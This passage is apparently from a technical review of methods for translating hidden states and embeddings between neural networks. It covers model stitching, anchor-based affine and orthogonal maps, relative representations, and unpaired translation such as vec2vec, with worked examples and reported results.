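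It is also less clear how to translate a steering vector with a nonlinear map. An affine map turns the difference δ between two states into Wδ wherever the states lie, but with a nonlinear map the result also depends on the starting state. If the map squares a number, adding 1 to a state of 1 changes the translation by 3, while adding 1 to a state of 3 changes it by 7. One has to either choose a typical starting state or translate the steered and unsteered states separately for every token.

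### Stitches that succeed without a match

Dery and colleagues trained their maps to predict text. A map trained on a task in this way may succeed without reproducing the vectors that the receiving network normally processes. Hernandez and colleagues stitched together every pair among 16 small image networks, at every combination of layers, and found that a late layer of one network could feed a much earlier layer of another with close to 90% accuracy. This is surprising because late layers should have discarded much of the image detail that an earlier layer normally receives. Either late layers keep that detail, or the stitch produces unrealistic vectors that still lead to the right answer. Hernandez and colleagues favoured the second explanation, but their measurements of how far the stitched vectors were from the normal ones were inconclusive.

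Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognise vectors that a given layer doesn't normally hold. In most cases, these detectors separated the output of task-trained stitches from real hidden states almost perfectly. The researchers also tested whether the layer that stitched best was the right one.

| Correct layer identified | Map trained on the task | Map fitted to the target's states |
|---|---|---|
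| Same layer, within one ResNet-18 | 64% | 100% |
| Same layer, within one vision transformer | 24% | 100% |
| Matching layer in another ResNet-18 | 35% | 66% |
| Matching layer in another vision transformer | 10% | 12% |

When similarity is measured with maps trained on the task, a layer often scores as more similar to some other layer than to itself. This happens even though all the maps were affine and the task-trained ones started from the directly fitted solution. Keeping the map simple is therefore not enough to prevent misleading similarity scores when the map is trained on the task.

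Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks with nothing relevant in common. One network had learned to name the colours of plain patches, and another to read grey handwritten digits. They assigned a digit to each colour and trained a stitch between the two. The joined network classified the patches with 100% accuracy, although the patches contain no digits. They also fed clustered random vectors to the later layers of a network trained on ImageNet and reached 97–100% accuracy, compared with 76% for that network on real photographs. They even joined an ImageNet network to the last layer of a birdsong classifier.

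Smith and colleagues think this works because the sender's vectors are well clustered, and the geometry supports their explanation. In a space of several hundred dimensions, an affine map can send ten cluster centres in general position to any ten places, just as it can send three anchors in a plane to any three targets. A nonlinear stitch can also rearrange clusters that no affine map could send to the right places.

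This objection applies less to Kotama and colleagues, because they didn't train their adapter on the task, and ten clusters couldn't explain half the variance of thousands of coordinates across ordinary text. But their two models share a tokenizer, and they haven't separated the effects of meaning, vocabulary, position and syntax. Predicting each target state from the current token alone would show how much of the R² comes from recognising words.

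### Stricter tests

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) requires translation to work in both directions and allows each model only a rotation with a scale factor. The method rotates both models' states into common coordinates, copies some of the source's coordinates into the target's state, and rotates the result back. It then checks whether the target behaves as the copied information implies. Unlike a general stitch, a rotation can't collapse all examples of a class onto one point. Grant applied the method to small recurrent networks and found that they can encode numbers differently depending on the task they have learned.

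Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose fitting the stitch on artificial images. They start from random noise and adjust it until the first network represents it almost exactly as it represents a given photograph, say of a cat. They then fit the stitch so that the joined network responds to the image as the second network does. The stitch learns the usual correspondence if the second network also responds to the image as a cat. If the second network responds to it only as noise, the stitch learns a false correspondence and fails when tested on real photographs.

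Athanasiadis and colleagues took a network that had learned to classify pictures by a coloured pixel added to each class and stitched it to a network trained on ordinary pictures. Standard stitching made the two look highly similar in their deeper layers, even when the map was fitted directly to the target's states. With the artificial images, agreement quickly fell to chance. The researchers also gave stitches access to pixel clues that neither network had learned to use, and the stitches exploited them under every standard way of fitting. So although fitting to hidden states is safer than training on the task, anchors that contain such a shortcut can still produce a misleading map.

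The new test may be too strict if the goal is only to translate hidden states. The affine hypothesis applies only to a given kind of input, and two networks can agree on every real photograph yet disagree on images made from noise. So far, Athanasiadis and colleagues have tested only image classifiers.

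## Translation from few paired examples, or none

Uniquely determining an affine map from a d-dimensional space requires at least d + 1 anchors, or 4,097 for hidden states with 4,096 entries. Each target coordinate has d weights and one offset, and each anchor supplies one equation for them. The anchors must also be in general position, since a thousand near-copies of one sentence constrain the map little more than one copy would.

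Anyone who can run both models on the same text can easily collect anchors (paired examples), often one per token. Anchors are scarce when a person has to write a translation or caption for each one, or when one model can't be run and only some of its vectors are available. Even so, researchers have fitted useful maps with a few hundred anchors, and even with none.

### Directions without anchors

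Suppose hidden states have three entries and average to zero in both models. Two anchors pair (1, 0, 0) in the first model with (0, 1, 0) in the second, and (0, 1, 0) with (0, 0, 1). The table shows where each kind of map can send the remaining axis, (0, 0, 1).

| Map fitted to the two anchors | Result for (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|
| Linear, no restriction | any vector |
| Linear, rank at most 2 | any vector of the form (0, a, b) |
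| Ridge regression | (0, 0, 0) |
| Orthogonal | (1, 0, 0) or (−1, 0, 0) |

In three dimensions, if the images of two axes are known, an orthogonal map must send the third axis to a unit vector at right angles to both, so only its sign is undetermined. In d dimensions, d − 1 independent exact pairs determine an orthogonal map up to a reflection. An unknown offset requires one more pair.

In ridge regression, any part of the source state that is orthogonal to every source anchor has no effect on the prediction. The prediction is a weighted sum of the target's anchor vectors, and that part adds nothing to the weights. Limiting the rank doesn't lower the minimum number of anchors, as the second row shows, but choosing k source directions in advance and discarding the rest lowers it to k + 1. Unpaired vectors are enough to find the directions in which the source varies most. Gabriel and colleagues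 chose their 100 directions this way, and the version they released uses 200, fitted on 400 texts.

With few anchors, the Procrustes method is riskier than ridge regression because it arbitrarily rotates the part of the space that the anchors don't cover. If the source and target both have variance v in that part, the expected squared error there is v for ridge regression and about 2v for the arbitrary rotation. Setting that part to zero after the rotation avoids the extra error.

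Each restriction on the map is a guess about how the two models' hidden states are related. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) proves that if two models give nearly the same dot products, an orthogonal map aligns them closely, which supports the guess of a rotation in that case. For models of different widths, *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) recommends ridge regression and argues that the map should have little capacity, because it should only convert coordinates, not learn anything new.

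Noise raises the number of anchors an unrestricted map needs. With exactly 4,097 anchors, least squares fits all their noise, and its error on new inputs is highest. By the formula used earlier for normally distributed inputs, the error falls to twice the unavoidable noise at about 8,200 anchors, and to 10% above it at about 45,000. Real hidden states vary mostly in far fewer directions than they have dimensions, which is why a penalised map or a rotation can do well with far fewer anchors. The rotation between CLIP and FLAVA hardly improved after roughly a thousand photographs.

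### Closed-form maps between pretrained networks

Maiorca and colleagues applied the Procrustes method, already used on word vectors, to pretrained image and text networks of different designs. They first scaled every coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1, using means and variances computed only from the anchors. They then fit the map, applied it, and undid the target's scaling. The table compares three of their maps on four more tasks from the frozen-classifier test.

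| Task | Own vectors | Affine, by gradient descent | Linear, by least squares | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, broad classes | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| AG News | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| DBpedia | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

They conclude that the relation between these networks is mostly orthogonal. But after scaling, both sets of anchors average to zero, so the best offset is zero and the first two maps in the table should be identical, yet the affine map does better on every task. This is probably because they used about as many anchors as dimensions, where exact least squares overfits most. Gradient descent usually stops before it has fitted the noise in weak directions, so it acts much like a ridge penalty. The rotation's lead over least squares is therefore poor evidence about the true relation.

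Results with unit-length vectors fit this explanation. Least squares dropped to 0.44 on DBpedia, and replacing its matrix with the nearest orthogonal one raised the score to 0.62. The replacement removes the extreme stretching that overfitting produces.

The results were different for image autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. With 1,000 anchors for 500 dimensions, the average cosine between translated and true vectors for MNIST was 0.94 with the affine map, 0.92 with least squares and 0.90 with the rotation. Maiorca and colleagues conclude that rotations are too narrow a class of maps for this case. They also varied the number of anchors on CIFAR-100, but leave the best number for a given task as an open problem.

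### Anchors as coordinates

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, had earlier avoided fitting a map. They describe each input by its similarity to the anchors. If e(x) is the hidden state for input x and a₁ to aₙ are the anchors, the relative representation is

r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₙ))).

Rotating or uniformly rescaling a model's hidden states does not change these cosines. Two models related in this way therefore give every input the same relative representation, even if their hidden states differ in width.

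They tested this on about 20,000 English words in two sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, with 300 random words as anchors. Matching each word to itself across the two sets averaged 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other on the rank-based score that Vulić and colleagues used, where 1 is perfect. The original vectors scored 0.00.

Relative representations also have the counting problem. Apart from the division by lengths, r(x) is a linear function of the hidden state, and it loses any part at right angles to all the anchors. Stretching the hidden space also changes r(x). For example, doubling the second coordinate turns (1, 1) into (1, 2), and its cosine with (1, 0) falls from 0.71 to 0.45. In the comparison by Maiorca and colleagues, relative representations scored 0.54 on the broad CIFAR-100 classes and 0.16 on DBpedia, far below every fitted map. They also require a classifier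 trained on relative representations, so an engineer can't reuse an existing one.

According to *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (2026), methods of this kind work with a few hundred paired examples, called anchors, within one modality but have needed far more across modalities. The paper proposes using a few pairs as anchors and matching many unpaired images and texts by their relative representations. It matches them with optimal transport, which matches two whole sets at the lowest total cost.

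### Behavioural directions from 300 prompts

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, use anchors to transfer directions for ten behaviours and topics, such as refusal, sentiment and mathematics, between models. They compute each direction in several source models, take its cosine with each model's vectors for 300 anchor prompts, and average the cosines across models. To build the direction in a new model, they sum that model's vectors for the same prompts, weighted by the averaged cosines.

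For a single source model, this procedure is equivalent to a linear map. If the rows of X and Y are the centred, unit-length anchor vectors of the two models, the map turns a direction v into vXᵀY. Ridge regression with a very large penalty gives the same map, up to scale. The map is stable with few anchors, but it overweights directions in which the models' anchor vectors vary most.

The five models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and Gemma 2 9B. The anchor versions of the same direction had an average cosine of 0.79 between models other than Gemma, and 0.19 between Gemma and the others. Kim and Han then trained classifiers on the anchor coordinates of four models and tested them on the one left out. The classifiers had to choose among ten behaviours, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. They were right 16% of the time when tested on Gemma and 83% on average when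 tested on the other models. Overweighting may explain part of Gemma's failure, since a few directions dominate the hidden states of a later Gemma model.

When Mistral was the new model, accuracy was 83.2% with 75 anchors and 84.3% with 600. But this task needs little detail because most of the ten categories come from different benchmarks, so a classifier can succeed by recognising mathematics problems or film reviews. Several anchors also come from these benchmarks, though none repeats a test prompt.

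Steering was less successful. The table shows how much each measure changed in Mistral between strong steering against a direction and strong steering towards it.

| Measure | Moved direction | Mistral's own | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of replies to risky prompts rated safe | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Anger minus joy | 0.53 | 1.17 | −0.12 |

On two other sets of refusal test prompts, the moved direction came closer to matching Mistral's own, scoring 0.43 against 0.44 on one set and 0.46 against 0.55 on the other. Kim and Han varied the number of anchors only for classification, so 75 anchors may be too few for steering.

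### Translation without any pairs

The corners of a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 can be matched to those of a rotated copy by comparing side lengths. This doesn't work for an equilateral triangle, because all its sides are equal. Translation without paired examples therefore depends on the two models' sets of vectors forming similar, irregular shapes.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, introduced vec2vec, which translates vectors between text-embedding models. They were concerned about security, because someone who steals a database of vectors but can't run the model that produced them could translate the vectors into a familiar model's space and recover information about the texts.

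In vec2vec, small nonlinear networks convert each model's vectors to and from a shared space. Training imposes three kinds of condition:

- A second network, trained to tell translated vectors from real ones, should fail.
- Translating a vector there and back, or into the shared space and back, should return the original.
- Translation should preserve the dot products between texts.

Dropping either the second model-to-model round trip or the dot-product condition reduced retrieval from 91% to zero for one pair of models. Training took one to seven days on a GPU and often failed. For two unrelated models, only 3 of 15 random starts reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed.

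Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced all this with a nearly orthogonal matrix, which takes less than ten minutes to fit on an ordinary processor.

1. Centre each model's vectors and scale them to length 1.
2. Sort each set into 20 clusters. Match the clusters across models by finding the pairing that makes the two tables of cosines between cluster centres most alike. Repeat this 30 times.
3. Use the matched centres as anchors for relative representations. Pair each source vector with the average of the 50 target vectors nearest to it in these coordinates.
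4. Fit a rotation to these artificial pairs.
5. Translate a sample of source vectors, pair each with the average of its 50 nearest target vectors, and fit a new rotation. Average the old and new matrices, and repeat 50 to 100 times.
6. Make one last correction with 500 clusters.

The method needed about 26,000 texts per model, with no text shared between models, while vec2vec used a million. Both methods learned from questions and Wikipedia answers. The table gives retrieval accuracy among 8,192 candidates, and its last column shows vec2vec's accuracy on medical records.

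| Translation | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec | vec2vec, medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite → GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| GTE → GTR | 91% | 98% | 12% |
| E5 → GTR | 82% | 96% | 1% |
| GTR → E5 | 84% | 98% | 1% |
| Stella → GTR | 100% | 96% | 56% |

Dar reports that translated vectors are matched to the right partner 96–100% of the time across all 20 directions between five models. The six directions among GTE, E5 and Stella don't test translation, because these models all derive from BERT and their untranslated vectors are already matched correctly at least 99% of the time. The other 14 results are impressive, since the fit used no true pairs and so can't have memorised any.

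Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, calls correspondence between inputs "a fundamental primitive" of alignment. Mini-vec2vec still relies on correspondence but estimates it, starting from 20 clusters. Matching individual vectors directly is much harder. When Jha and colleagues tried optimal transport on two sets of vectors made from the same texts, it found almost no correct matches between unrelated models.

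These results partly support the affine hypothesis. A nonlinear translator was not clearly better at identifying texts, so a nearly orthogonal map captures enough to tell thousands of them apart. For the 14 unrelated directions, the average cosine between translated and true vectors was 0.49 to 0.60 after centring, so even with the best scale factor, the map explains only about 24–36% of the variance. The cosines for vec2vec are higher, but they include the large mean vector that Dar removes, so they don't show whether the nonlinear part explains more.

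Text-embedding models are also a favourable case because developers usually train them to compare texts by cosine, which favours a rotation for the same reason as in CLIP-type models. Translation to and from CLIP was still much worse, with vec2vec's accuracy ranging from 0% to 72%. Neither paper tests token-level hidden states inside a language model, where uneven stretching is common.

Both methods also assume that the two sets of texts cover similar subjects. Jha and colleagues trained on question-and-answer vectors from both models, even for the medical test. Someone who had stolen only a medical database would have no question-and-answer vectors from the unknown model.

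### Which anchors to add

Additional anchors help most when they vary in directions where the existing ones vary little. Suppose 10,000 anchors have a standard deviation of 1 along one direction and 0.1 along another. The error variance of the estimated effect is then 100 times larger for the second direction than for the first. Adding 100 anchors with a standard deviation of 1 along the second direction provides as much information about it as the original 10,000. This may be why 128 texts from the task repaired most of the damage in maps fitted on unrelated text.

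A useful check needs only the source model. For a new input whose centred state is the row vector x, compute

x(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹xᵀ,

where the rows of X are the centred source anchors. A large value means the anchors say little about this kind of input, and similar inputs are good candidates to add. If the value is small but the translation is still bad, more inputs of the same kind will probably not help.

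The best paired examples, or anchors, usually come from the task. For a classifier, Moschella and colleagues recommend anchors from every class. For steering chat models, the anchors should include the special tokens around each turn, which general web text lacks. Rare languages and symbols need deliberate sampling for the same reason. Tokens whose vectors have very large norms are better fitted separately, so that they don't distort the map for ordinary tokens.

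### A shortage of anchors or a nonlinear relation

To tell the two apart, one can plot held-out error against the number of anchors for both kinds of map, as proposed earlier for RWKV and Pythia. The penalties need to be retuned for each number of anchors, because a setting that suits 1,000 anchors may badly degrade a map fitted on 100,000.

Two cases extend the earlier example with 4,096 inputs. The target has variance 1 in both. In the first, as before, the true relation is affine with noise of variance 0.4. In the second, the noise has variance 0.3 and a curved part of the relation has variance 0.1. The nonlinear map is fitted by least squares on the source entries and their squares, so it can represent the curved part. The least-squares formula gives the approximate errors.

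| Anchors | Affine map, either case | Nonlinear map, affine relation | Nonlinear map, curved relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 2.21 | 1.66 |
| 20,000 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 50,000 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 200,000 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

The affine map's error is the same in both cases because the map treats the curved part as noise, so its error curve alone can't reveal nonlinearity. With 20,000 anchors, the two maps do equally well on the curved relation, and a researcher who stopped there would miss the curvature. The evidence for a nonlinear relation is a gap between the two maps' errors that remains after both error curves have flattened.

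If both curves flatten at the same high error, the source state probably lacks the information, or the nonlinear map is the wrong kind to extract it. Trying another source layer or a larger network is then more likely to help than collecting more anchors.

A quicker check is to compare the affine map's error on its anchors with its error on held-out inputs. In the example, with 10,000 anchors, the error is 0.24 on the anchors and 0.68 on held-out inputs, so more anchors should help. With 200,000 anchors, the errors are 0.39 and 0.41, so adding more would help little.

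A plateau can also be misleading if the number of texts limits the whole experiment. Gabriel and colleagues first interpreted a plateau in their results as a property of the models, then traced it to their sample size.
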